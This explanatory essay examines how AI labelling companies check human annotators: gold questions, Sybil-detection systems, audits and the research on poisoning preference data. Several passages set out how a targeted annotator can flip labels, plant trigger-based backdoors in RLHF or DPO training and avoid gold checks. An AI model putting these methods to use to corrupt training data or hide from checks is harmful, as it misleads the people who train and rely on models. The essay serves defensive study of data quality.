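*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes how human labels shape a language model. A company first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations, which are example conversations of the kind it wants. Then workers, usually called annotators, see two answers the model wrote to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers as people would, and the company trains the language model to write answers that score highly. An alternative, direct preference optimization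 (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly.

Annotators can legitimately prefer different things, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs*, so many comparisons have no agreed answer. The golden-questions paper by Liu and colleagues gives the example of two answers to "What is the history of the bed?" Both trace beds from simple ancient platforms through medieval canopies to adjustable beds, and neither is clearly better.

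The usual statistical model treats each label as a random draw from the population's preferences. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a careful annotator chooses A with a probability of 70%. If the requester makes this pair a gold item and uses one expert's choice as the key, and that choice is also a draw from the population, a careful annotator matches it 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Someone tossing a coin matches it 50% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate takes about 240 such gold answers. If 98% of people prefer A, a handful is enough.

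### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Liu and colleagues therefore use gold to measure effort. Their model gives each annotator a single number, θ, between 0 and 1. In one version, the annotator takes care over each comparison with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. In another, θ controls how strongly the difference in quality between two answers affects the choice:

P(first answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(r₁ − r₂)))

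Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores that an ideal reward model would give the two answers. With θ = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of comparisons. If the first answer scores two points higher, a fully committed annotator (θ = 1) chooses it 88% of the time, one with θ = 0.5 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with θ = 0 chooses it half the time.

The annotator knows that a bonus depends on the company's estimate of θ from n gold answers, and chooses the effort that best balances pay and work.

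If a careful annotator gets 98% of clear gold items right, then in the version with coin tosses, someone who takes care on a fraction θ of the items scores 0.5 + 0.48θ on average. If the bonus requires a score of 80%, an annotator with 100 gold answers can take care on only 80% of the comparisons and miss the bonus about once in 200 times. With 400 gold answers, luck matters less, so the annotator can drop to 72% at the same risk. As the number of gold answers grows, the effort needed falls towards 62.5%, which gives an average score of exactly 80%. More gold makes the test more precise, but the company also has to raise the passing score to keep effort up.

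This is why the main theorem is pessimistic. Liu and colleagues prove that a company can design a bonus that induces the effort it wants, with a variance in the pass-or-fail outcome that shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(n log n)

They also prove that no pass-or-fail bonus of this kind can guarantee a faster rate. The variance matters because annotators dislike risky pay, so the more the bonus depends on luck, the more the company has to pay to attract them. If annotators didn't mind risk, a single gold question would be enough.

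For an annotator whose effort never changes, the variance shrinks exponentially with the number of gold answers. Someone with a constant 90% chance of answering each gold question correctly scores below 80% about 3.3% of the time with 25 gold answers and 0.08% of the time with 100, so the variance falls about 40-fold. At the rate in the theorem, the same increase in gold answers cuts the variance by a factor of only 2.4.

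*How Humans Help LLMs* suggests paying in proportion to measured quality instead, so that workers have no threshold to stay just above. The gap between the company's result and the ideal one then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of gold answers, so going from 25 to 100 gold answers divides the gap by four. This is the fastest rate any contract can achieve in that model. In the more general setting of the golden-questions paper, the advantage of proportional pay is less clear.

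### Choosing gold with a reward model

To pick gold by a reward model's certainty, Liu and colleagues give both answers in each pair to an existing model, convert the scores into a probability p that people prefer the first one, and calculate the certainty as

2 × |½ − p|

A three-point difference in score gives p = 0.95 and a certainty of 0.91, while a 0.2-point difference gives p = 0.55 and a certainty of 0.10. The pairs with the highest certainty become the gold questions.

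The researchers tested this on six preference datasets. For most of them, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Two other reward models gave similar results. However, the preferences in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people. The researchers also left out ties in one dataset and, in another, pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, which removes many of the hardest comparisons.

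In one experiment, 90 people on Prolific each chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were gold. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both gold items right received a bonus of half that amount. For 45 people, the gold items were the two comparisons that the reward model was most certain about. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence telling them which answer to select.

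| Type of gold | Accuracy on the other seven items, both gold items right | Accuracy on the other seven items, at least one gold item wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gap was wider for realistic gold, as the theory predicts, but the experiment was small. The two gaps differed by 4.1 points, or about 0.3 of an item per person across the seven other items. Chance alone would typically make them differ by about five points, even if each group of 45 had split evenly between people who passed and people who failed. Those seven items also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment provides no evidence about contested comparisons.

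### An annotator who flips one topic

No value of θ describes a targeted attacker, who works hard on every comparison but answers some of them dishonestly.

Suppose the shop collects 20,000 comparisons, with one label each, to train a chatbot that advises customers. Of these, 400 are about one shoe brand. An attacker labels 1,000 comparisons on each of five accounts, and about 100 of those 5,000 are about the brand. On these 100, the attacker always chooses the answer that flatters the brand, even when they think the franker one is better. They label the rest as well as they can.

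The shop takes 100 gold items at random from the 2,000 comparisons that make up the most certain tenth of its data. Whether an answer is too kind to a brand is partly a matter of taste, so suppose only four of those 2,000 are about the brand. There is about an 81% chance that none of the four ends up in the gold, in which case all five accounts look like perfectly committed annotators. If the shop drew its gold from all 20,000 comparisons, the chance of missing the brand would be only 13%, but much of the gold would have no settled answer.

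Even an account that gets two brand items wrong out of 100 would get its bonus, because under the model those errors imply careful answers on 96% of the comparisons.

Suppose 70% of honest annotators prefer the franker answer. When the attacker supplies a quarter of the brand's labels, the share of labels favoring that answer falls to 52.5%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score advantage of a frank answer drops from 0.85 to 0.10, so a reward model trained on these labels would score frank answers barely higher than less frank ones. The attacker would have flipped about 70 labels, or 0.35% of the data.

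Checking whether annotators agree with themselves doesn't help here either. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes this kind of self-consistency monitoring, which needs no answer key, as an alternative to expert checks. If the shop repeats a comparison, a careful annotator will usually make the same choice again, while someone choosing at random will do so half the time. The attacker passes because they favor the brand both times.

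### Written answers

A demonstration has no answer key because many texts can answer the same prompt well. Liu and colleagues' theory covers demonstrations by assuming that some function scores the quality of each text, with the scores spread around the writer's effort level, but the requester still has to find such a function.

For some written work, comparison with a reference text is good enough. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a system for calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Three annotators transcribe the calls, translate them into English and extract facts such as the diseases mentioned. Each batch of 30 calls contains three hidden gold calls that trusted people, such as doctors, have already annotated. The software scores transcripts by how many characters would have to change to match the reference, and the pass mark is 85%. A neural model scores translations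 on whether they have the same meaning as the reference, and the extracted facts are checked against the key. The pass mark for both is 90%. Khan calls these pass marks educated guesses.

A call becomes gold automatically once trusted people have written all three of its annotations, so the gold pool grows without anyone curating it. When the system gives a gold call to an annotator, it saves a copy of the reference so that later edits don't change old scores.

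These scores measure general skill better than they detect a single serious error. Khan's example is a transcriber who hears "malaria" instead of "measles". In a 3,000-character transcript, that changes at most seven characters and lowers the score by about 0.2 points. The extraction score is more likely to catch the error because it specifically checks the disease name.

The other 27 calls have no reference, so a reviewer reads each one and either accepts it or returns it with comments. The annotator corrects each returned call and resubmits it until the reviewer accepts it.

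Chatbot work depends even more on reviewers, because the standards for a good answer are loose. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. Their guide defines an excellent answer as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help, and has a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Two careful people could apply that definition and choose different answers.

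### Checks at labelling companies

Much of the recent reporting on these companies concerns workers who submit text from chatbots. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some contractors who review other people's work for OpenAI look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which are described as unreliable in their instructions, and must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They are also not allowed to tell workers why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

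These checks test who wrote an answer. A saboteur who writes everything by hand passes them.

Scale AI reportedly had trouble catching much cruder offenders. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into the company's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. Contributors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot text, and many still got paid because there were too few reviewers to find them all. Some whom the company caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location. Managers advised supervisors to vet submissions with ZeroGPT, an AI detector. Scale disputed the story and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers.

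TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets in which Scale AI had labeled its contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Such a label may not stay with the person who earned it, because someone who buys an account that has passed its tests also gets its good record. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports on a black market in European accounts for AI training work, where one advertisement showed a dashboard associated with Scale's subsidiary Outlier.

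One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the models, and at other times chose at random. Hidden gold questions with clear answers would catch this quickly, because someone who did each half the time would get about a quarter of them right. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

### How much corrupted data it takes

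That doubt is reasonable if the harm depends on the share of corrupted labels. Several experiments have tested how much corrupted data it takes to plant a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious annotator who labels harmful answers as better whenever the prompt contains a trigger. They used a public dataset from Anthropic and Llama 2 models, which are now far out of date. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed about the same. Changing the final chatbot took about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000. Fewer were enough when training lasted longer or when the attack covered a single topic, such as murder.

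Gold questions would not have helped much against this attacker. In that dataset, the same annotator wrote the prompt and chose between the two answers, so the attacker wrote the prompts they targeted, and nobody can prepare a gold answer to a prompt that hasn't been written yet. Rando and Tramèr note that having one person write the prompts and another compare the answers would make the process more robust.

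Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenged the idea that honest data dilutes bad data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Adding 250 corrupted documents was enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while adding 100 was not. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

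These were the kind of documents that companies collect from the web, not annotators' labels. But the team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the work of people who write demonstrations. The number of corrupted examples determined whether the backdoor worked, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They studied only simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive later stages. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

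Later work has found limits to the constant-number rule. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to answer someone called Michael in German. In one model, with 100,000 clean examples, 500 corrupted examples produced the behaviour but 400 did not. In other runs with 500 corrupted examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average training batch contained less than one corrupted example. With 1,500 corrupted examples, the effect remained strong even with 400,000 clean ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity also depends on how far its training has progressed.

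Comparisons give an attacker less control than documents do, because an annotator usually only chooses between two answers that a model wrote. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls an annotator who can change only the label arguably the most realistic threat, and shows that an attacker can often produce the same reward model with fewer flips than a simple attack would use. By contrast, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work in which an attacker may need to add many comparisons to mislead training. Rando and Tramèr tested only one dataset size, so their 5% doesn't show whether the number or the share of corrupted comparisons matters more.

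A company can also try to limit the damage during training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that removes the K comparisons with the most influence on the model, or gives them less weight. This needs no gold questions, but the company has to choose K without knowing how many labels an attacker has flipped, and some of the comparisons it removes will have honest labels.

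## Do known answers do more when combined with other workers' answers?

Every gold check described so far judges an account only by its own gold answers. This helps someone who spreads bad work over many accounts, because each account answers too few gold items to stand out. A requester who knew which accounts belonged together could combine their gold answers.

Answers to the real items can reveal which accounts are run by the same person. These items have no answer key, but they far outnumber the gold questions, and one person's accounts tend to give the same answers to them, including the same wrong ones.

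### Judging accounts in groups

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, built a system called SADU on this idea. Their attacker runs many automated accounts that give the same answer to each question, whether or not it is right. SADU first measures the similarity of every pair of workers:

similarity = R × (agreements − disagreements) / n

Here n is the number of questions both workers answered, and R shrinks the score of pairs with little in common:

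R = 2 / (1 + 1.3^(−n)) − 1

One shared question gives R = 0.13, three give 0.37 and ten give 0.86.

Their small example has five workers and eight questions, each with the options 0, 1 and 2. Workers 3, 4 and 5 belong to one attacker.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Worker 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 2 |
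| Worker 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 | – | – | – |
| Worker 3 | 2 | – | 0 | 2 | – | 0 | – | – |
| Worker 4 | – | – | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worker 5 | – | 2 | – | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A majority vote gets questions 3, 4, 7 and 8 wrong. It also makes worker 4 look perfect, because all six of that worker's answers match the majority, while worker 1, who is always right, agrees with the majority on only two of six.

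SADU starts by merging the most similar pair, workers 3 and 4, who agreed on all three questions they shared and so score 0.37. Workers 1 and 2 merge next, with a score of 0.26. SADU then compares groups by the average similarity of their members, and worker 5 joins workers 3 and 4 with an average of 0.055. Merging stops when the highest remaining average falls below a threshold, set at the similarity expected between an honest worker and one who answers at random, plus a margin of 0.10. With L options, a random answer matches anyone else's 1/L of the time, so the threshold for a pair is R × (2/L − 1) + 0.10. The two groups left in the example average −0.20, well below their threshold of about zero.

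SADU first uses gold questions at this step. Suppose questions 2 and 8 are gold. A group passes a gold question if more of its members got it right than wrong. The group of workers 1 and 2 passes both, and the group of workers 3, 4 and 5 fails both. Worker 3 never saw a gold question, but SADU still excludes worker 3 because of the answers of workers 4 and 5.

In the experiments, a group had to pass 70% of its gold questions, or 60% on a harder task. SADU makes no decision about workers with fewer than five answers. It can also leave groups of one or a few workers undecided until they have answered more gold questions.

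In simulations with 100 workers, 60 of them Sybil accounts, a majority vote was right about a quarter of the time on questions with four options, no better than guessing. Removing the accounts that SADU flagged raised this to between 70% and 100%, depending on how accurate the honest workers were. Even when honest workers were only 70% accurate, SADU found all the Sybil accounts, and 91% of the accounts it flagged were Sybils. Questions with two options were harder, because honest workers and Sybils agree by chance more often. On these, SADU found 83% of the Sybils, and the final accuracy was 85%, compared with 51% without SADU.

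Yuan and colleagues also added simulated Sybils to three sets of real workers' answers. SADU restored almost all the lost accuracy when Sybils were in the majority, but it detected them less well when they were only about 10% of workers, because a small group of accounts rarely answers the same questions. A crude attacker does little harm with so few accounts, but a targeted attacker can do a lot with two if both happen to be assigned the review it is targeting.

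SADU had one live test, on the platform ChinaCrowds, in a two-option task with 12 workers. After 300 answers it flagged seven of the ten accounts then active. Six were Sybils sharing a bank account, and the seventh was an honest worker. It then classified two newcomers correctly after six questions each. The test was very small, and the platform could have caught those six Sybils from their payment details.

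### More gold for suspicious accounts

Yuan and colleagues don't cover strategic Sybil attacks because, they argue, such attacks take a lot of manual work and can't be detected from answers alone. They suggest looking at other information, such as user profiles.

Yue Wang, Ke Wang and Chunyan Miao addressed strategic attackers in 2020 with a system called TDSSA. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Quality control and cost management in crowdsourcing*, describes an attacker whose robot accounts share random labels to outvote independent workers and use tricks to avoid detection. Jin, Gong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RCTD* that TDSSA gives each worker a score for Sybil-like behaviour instead of sorting groups into good and bad. Workers with suspicious scores get more gold items, and TDSSA gives Sybils and poor workers less weight when it combines the answers. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing*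 (2022) describes what appears to be the same system as assigning gold by probability, with an online component to cope with a shortage of gold.

TDSSA also disguises the gold questions from the attacker. This matters more than usual here, because an account that recognises its extra gold questions can answer them carefully and escape suspicion.

If the total share of gold questions is fixed, giving more to suspicious workers leaves fewer to catch dishonest workers who don't look suspicious. Suppose the shop can make 10% of its questions gold, and a fifth of its workers look suspicious. It could give the suspects 30% gold and everyone else 5%. If one wrong gold answer meant exclusion, a dishonest suspect would corrupt about 2.3 real items on average before being excluded, compared with 9 if everyone got 10% gold. A dishonest worker who didn't look suspicious would corrupt 19.

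The available accuracy figures for TDSSA come from Jin and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, RCTD. RCTD uses no gold questions and keeps each worker's weight roughly in line with their past approval rate on the platform. The researchers added Sybils to four real datasets and had the Sybils share answers 90% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy of the final labels, with an ordinary weighted vote (CRH) for comparison.

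| Sybil share of workers | Weighted vote, no gold | TDSSA | RCTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 86.1% | 87.1% | 89.0% |
| 40% | 69.5% | 83.8% | 86.8% |
| 60% | 43.3% | 79.8% | 76.6% |

Gold helped a lot compared with plain weighted voting, and TDSSA beat RCTD once Sybils were a clear majority. The comparison probably overstates RCTD's performance, because Jin and colleagues simulated honest workers' approval rates from their true accuracy, which a real platform doesn't know.

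The Sybils in these tests were also easy to tell from honest workers, since even the most accurate ones were right only 45% of the time. In the shop's job, an attacker's account that is wrong only about one shoe brand is much harder to tell apart. If honest workers are 90% accurate and spread their mistakes evenly, two of them agree on 81.5% of the reviews they share, while an honest worker and the attacker's account agree on about 80%. With three options and plenty of shared reviews, SADU keeps groups apart only when they agree on less than about 38% of those reviews.

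So SADU would put the attacker's accounts in the same group as the honest workers, and the group would pass its gold questions. Pooling then helps the attacker, because if one of those accounts missed a gold review of the brand, honest members who got it right would outvote it and the group would still pass that question.

### Agreement as a second answer key

Gold gives a reliable verdict on a few items. Agreement with other workers gives a less reliable verdict on all of them. Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdEval*, score each worker against a mixed answer key, using the true answer where an item is gold and the majority answer everywhere else. If y is a worker's true accuracy on two-option questions, r the gold share and P the chance that the majority is wrong, the worker's expected score is

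y + (1 − r) × P × (1 − 2y)

If 10% of the questions are gold and the majority is wrong on half the items, a worker who is right 90% of the time scores 54% and one who is right 30% of the time scores 48%, so the requester can barely tell them apart. Raising the gold share to 50% changes the scores to 70% and 40%.

CrowdEval therefore changes the gold share as the workforce changes. After each round, it uses the scores to classify workers as reliable or malicious, counting careless workers as malicious. It then chooses the next round's gold share by weighing the cost of gold against the expected error in the scores. It adds extra gold to correct for majority voting, which makes a workforce look better than it is. If six of ten workers give the same wrong answer and the other four are right, majority voting marks the six as correct and puts accuracy at 60% when it is actually 40%.

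Qiu and colleagues show how scoring workers by agreement alone can fail, using a Mechanical Turk record of 25 rounds, each with 20 two-option questions. After the 13th round, about half the workers turned malicious and the majority's accuracy collapsed, but the agreement scores did not reflect the change. In tests on Mechanical Turk data where about half the workers were malicious, their method, CrowdEval, estimated workers' reliability with at least 59.1% less error than earlier methods at the same total pay.

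This works when bad behaviour shows up in a worker's overall accuracy. A targeted attacker who corrupts 2% of items would count as reliable, so CrowdEval would not raise the gold share.

### What a few trusted answers can guarantee

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) study how well a requester can pick the best items from a large collection, such as the best chatbot answers, when the bad workers may do anything and may even be the majority.

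In their basic setting, n workers rate n items on a scale from 0 to 1, and each worker rates at most k items chosen at random. At least αn workers are reliable, which means that their ratings match the requester's own on average and that their errors are independent. The rest can collude and can know exactly how the reliable workers behave. The requester personally rates k₀ items and wants the best βn. The theorem requires, up to constant factors,

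k ≥ 1/(βα³ε⁴) and k₀ ≥ log(1/(αβε))/(βε²)

Then, with probability at least 99%, the requester can find βn items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best βn. Neither k nor k₀ grows with the size of the collection.

The proof again groups workers. Reliable workers roughly agree, so they form a cluster of at least αn people, and at most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. The requester's own ratings show which cluster to trust. Without them, the problem has no solution when fewer than half the workers are reliable, because attackers can copy the reliable workers' pattern of ratings but attach it to different items. Two workers rarely rate the same items, so the algorithm looks for structure in the whole table of ratings instead of comparing pairs of workers. The requester rates its items after everyone else has finished, so there are no gold questions for attackers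 to detect while they work.

The formula for k gives 12.8 million ratings per worker if half the workers are reliable, the requester wants the best 10%, ε is 0.05, and the unstated constant is taken as 1. Steinhardt and colleagues think their k is probably higher than necessary, though k₀ is close to the minimum. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the amount of work scales.

The theorem also allows for a targeted attacker in its assumptions, but it doesn't protect the items that attacker cares about. Suppose a company picks 2,000 of 20,000 answers with ε = 0.05. The result can contain 100 worthless answers in place of perfect ones and still satisfy the theorem, so an attacker could slip in 40 bad answers about one shoe brand. Ruling that out requires ε below 0.02, which multiplies the ratings per worker by about 39.

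In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) want to learn a rule that labels new items, for example by whether a review mentions a problem. They assume that a known family of rules contains a correct rule, f*, and that a computer could efficiently learn a rule from this family using m correctly labelled random examples. With probability 1 − δ, the learned rule would be wrong on at most a share ε of items. More than a fraction α of the workers always answer according to f*, and the others can answer in any way.

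Under these assumptions, the requester can learn a rule to the same standard from O(m) examples (at most a constant multiple of m). Each example needs O(1/α) labels on average, each worker labels O(1/α) examples, and the requester must supply at most 2/α trusted answers.

If only a tenth of the workers are perfect, 20 trusted answers are enough, however long the job is. One can use each trusted answer on an item the workers disagree on and remove everyone who got it wrong. Perfect workers are never removed, so if each answer removes at least 5% of the original pool, 18 answers leave only the perfect tenth.

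This guarantee does limit a targeted attacker if ε is small compared with the fraction of items targeted. If the brand makes up 2% of reviews and ε is 0.2%, the rule can be wrong on at most a tenth of the brand's reviews. Reducing ε also requires a much smaller increase in m here, since m grows only slightly faster than 1/ε.

This result depends on some workers being perfect. A worker who is 90% accurate doesn't count, and if honest people disagree about a review, there may be no f* to agree with. Awasthi and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows for mistakes. It requires at least half the workers to be good, meaning that they differ from f* on at most a share ε of items, and the bad ones to differ on at least 4ε. An algorithm can then, with high probability, identify all the good workers without including any bad ones. But suppose good workers are 99% accurate, so that ε is 1%, and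 an attacker with the same skill also corrupts 2% of items. The attacker is wrong on about 3% of items, which is above the 1% limit for good workers but below the 4% minimum for bad ones, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### One attacker with one account

An attacker who works alone with a single account copies nobody, so there is no group to find. SADU would either place the account among the honest workers or leave it undecided and send it gold of its own, in which case the shop would face the problem of coverage again. The attacker would also score low for Sybil-like behaviour, and so would get fewer gold questions than before if the shop moved its gold towards suspects.

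The number of other answers limits the damage a lone attacker can do. Someone who does 90 pages of the shop's job labels about 16 real reviews of the brand, and two other people label each of those reviews. One false answer lowers a review's accuracy by 16 to 29 percentage points, so the attacker spoils about three to five labels.

Those other answers can also expose the attacker. When the other two workers report the same problem in a review of the brand, an honest worker who is 90% accurate contradicts them about one time in ten, while the attacker, who always says "neither", contradicts them every time. Three contradictions in a row are strong evidence of an attack, and the shop can find them without gold questions about the brand. But it has to compare workers brand by brand, because the attacker's overall agreement with other workers is only about 1.5 points lower than an honest worker's.

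Each chatbot comparison has only one label, so there are no other workers' answers to outvote the attacker's or compare them with. An attacker who labels 1,000 of the 20,000 comparisons would give about 20 of the 400 labels on the brand. If 70% of honest annotators prefer the franker answer, the attacker would lower that answer's share of the labels to 66.5%. In a team of seven who split the work evenly, the attacker would give a seventh of the labels and lower the share to 60%.

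Paying for a second label on a tenth of the comparisons would cover about two of the 20 that the lone attacker labeled. Even if the second annotator disagreed with the attacker on both, this would be weak evidence of an attack, because honest annotators disagree with each other on 42% of such comparisons. If one worker in 50 is an attacker, two disagreements raise the probability that this worker is an attacker from 2% to about 5%.

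## Which checks reach the items that gold misses?

Audits can reach any real item, because the requester picks items for an expert to re-answer only after the worker has submitted them. The worker therefore can't tell while labelling which items will be checked. If the requester picks at random, contested and rare items are audited in proportion to their share of the job, so an attacker can't count on the items they target going unchecked.

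### What a random audit costs

Each audited item needs an expert answer that the requester can use only once. A gold review in the shop's job also needs one expert answer, but it tests about 29 workers, while an audited review tests at most three. As de Alfaro and colleagues point out, a supervisor who checks an item can judge everyone who worked on it. Auditing a chatbot comparison that has a single label therefore tests only one worker.

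If a share e of the items is corrupted, n random audits all miss with probability (1 − e)^n, the same formula as for gold against a worker who corrupts items at random. A 95% chance of auditing at least one corrupted item takes about 3/e audits, almost regardless of the size of the job. When e is 0.1%, that is about 3,000 audits, or 100 hours of expert time at two minutes each.

Attacks on preference data can involve shares not much larger than that. *SAFER* (2025) summarises work in which poisoning 0.5% of the data planted a backdoor, and other work in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate the model. Finding one of the altered items would take about 600 audits in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

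Drug researchers use the same rule in reverse. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if none of n patients in a trial has a certain side effect, the upper 95% limit on its rate is 3/n. So if the shop audits 300 of its 20,000 chatbot comparisons and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of the 20,000, or 200, could still be corrupted.

The rule also applies to subgroups, but the limit is much higher there because fewer audits cover them. The shoe brand accounts for 2% of the comparisons, so only about six of the 300 audits would concern it. With so few, the shop needs the exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For six audits that find no errors, the limit is 39%, so an attacker could have flipped a third of the brand's labels and the audits could still have found nothing wrong.

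### Aiming the audits

The requester can improve the chance of finding corrupted items, without doing more audits, by guessing where those items are. Suppose a job has 10,000 items, 20 of them corrupted, and the requester can audit 300. A random audit includes at least one of the 20 about 46% of the time. If all 20 are in a suspect category of 1,000 items and the requester audits only that category, the chance is above 99.9%. If none of them are in that category, the audits find nothing.

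| How the requester uses 300 audits | Chance of auditing a corrupted item if the guess is right | Chance if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 46% | 46% |
| Half at random, half in the suspect category | 97% | 26% |
| All in the suspect category | over 99.9% | 0% |

Splitting the audits beats the purely random plan if the guess has more than about a 27% chance of being right. Putting all the audits into the suspect category does even better, but only if the requester is more than about 90% sure of the guess.

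The most obvious way to guess which items a worker might mislabel is to ask who would gain from a wrong label. In the shop's case, that might be a shoe company, a competitor or a seller whose returns are under review. The requester can also look for items where a few labels decide something important, such as the total for a small brand.

Software can help when there is too much data to read. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find records that clash with similar ones. The method shows a language model one record as a worked example and measures how much this changes the probability the model gives to a similar record's answer. A top-rated answer is suspect if it makes the model worse at predicting other top-rated answers to similar prompts.

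In one dataset, an AI judge confirmed errors in 18 of 70 flagged pairs of records, 4.5 times the 4 of 70 it confirmed in a random control group. In a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the ratio was 2.2. Scoring the 160,800 comparisons in that set took less than ten hours on one graphics processor.

If planted labels stood out as much as the errors in the first dataset, the number of audits would fall from 3,000 to about 670. But those errors occurred naturally, and a careful attacker would plant labels that look consistent. Someone who supplied most of the labels on a topic and slanted them all the same way might leave no inconsistencies for the software to detect.

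Tax authorities also have to choose between random and targeted audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, describe how the US Internal Revenue Service audits returns flagged by a risk model and separately examines a stratified random sample of about 15,000 a year. The random sample reveals new kinds of underpayment and supplies the data for the risk model. In simulations on past returns, auditing only the riskiest recovered money well but gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment. Adding even a small number of random audits greatly reduced the bias.

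A requester can also do both with one sample, by auditing suspect items more often and dividing each result by the item's chance of being chosen. If the shop audits half of the brand's items and one in 200 of the rest, each error on the brand counts as two and each error elsewhere counts as 200. The total is an unbiased estimate of the errors in the whole job.

An attacker who learns where the audits go will move to targets that are audited less. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an attacker who knows how likely each target is to be audited and picks the most profitable one. Suppose corrupting the labels of brand A is worth $200 to the attacker and corrupting those of brand B $100. The shop can audit only one brand, and if it catches the attacker, the attacker gets nothing and pays a $100 fine. If the shop always audits A, the attacker corrupts B and makes $100.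 If it audits A 60% of the time and B 40%, the attacker can expect to make only $20 from either. Raising the fine to about $141 and splitting the audits 59% to 41% reduces the expected profit on both brands to zero.

In the solution that Blocki and colleagues derive, every target that gets any audits is equally attractive to the attacker. The shop can publish these audit rates without making them less effective.

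### Gold for sensitive categories

The shop can also cover more of the reviews it worries about by writing gold questions for that brand. Five gold reviews of the brand, out of 100 in total, are enough to expose an attacker who always answers "neither" for it, as long as the shop scores the brand separately.

Adding many more gold reviews of the brand would make the checks easier to guess. A worker who sees 900 real reviews and all 100 gold ones sees about 18 real reviews of the brand. With five gold reviews of the brand, about one in five of its reviews is a check. With 30, more than 60% are, and an attacker who works this out can answer honestly on that brand and target another that the extra checks don't protect. At five gold reviews per category, the shop's 100 gold reviews cover 20 categories.

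An attacker could also falsify fewer reviews. Someone who falsifies four of the 18 real reviews, and gold ones at the same rate, has about a 28% chance of getting all five gold reviews right, but does less than a quarter of the damage of falsifying all 18. Or the attacker could falsify only ambiguous reviews, which rarely make good gold questions.

### More answers on high-stakes items

Contested items are easier to protect with extra independent answers and an expert who settles the disagreements. In the shop's chatbot data, two more labels on each of the 400 brand comparisons would add 800 labels to the job, an increase of 4%.

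The larger burden is on the expert's time. If 70% of honest annotators prefer the franker answer, all three annotators on a comparison would agree only 37% of the time, so the expert would have to settle about 250 of the 400 comparisons.

This check fails when all three labels agree on the answer the attacker wants. With honest annotators, about 11 of the 400 comparisons would get three votes for the flattering answer. If the attacker supplies a quarter of the labels, the number rises to about 43. An attacker with more accounts would succeed more often, so the extra labels should come from people the shop has reason to think are unconnected, such as staff or a different agency.

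Some evidence supports sending the items that judges disagree on to experts, though it concerns honest errors. For *SynthAVE* (2026), a dataset of product attributes labelled by AI models, an expert audited 400 items and overturned 12 labels. All 12 were among the roughly 300 items on which a panel of 21 judges had disagreed, an error rate of 4%. The expert found no errors in the other 100 or so items, which were unanimous, but by the rule of three the error rate for such items could still be as high as 3%.

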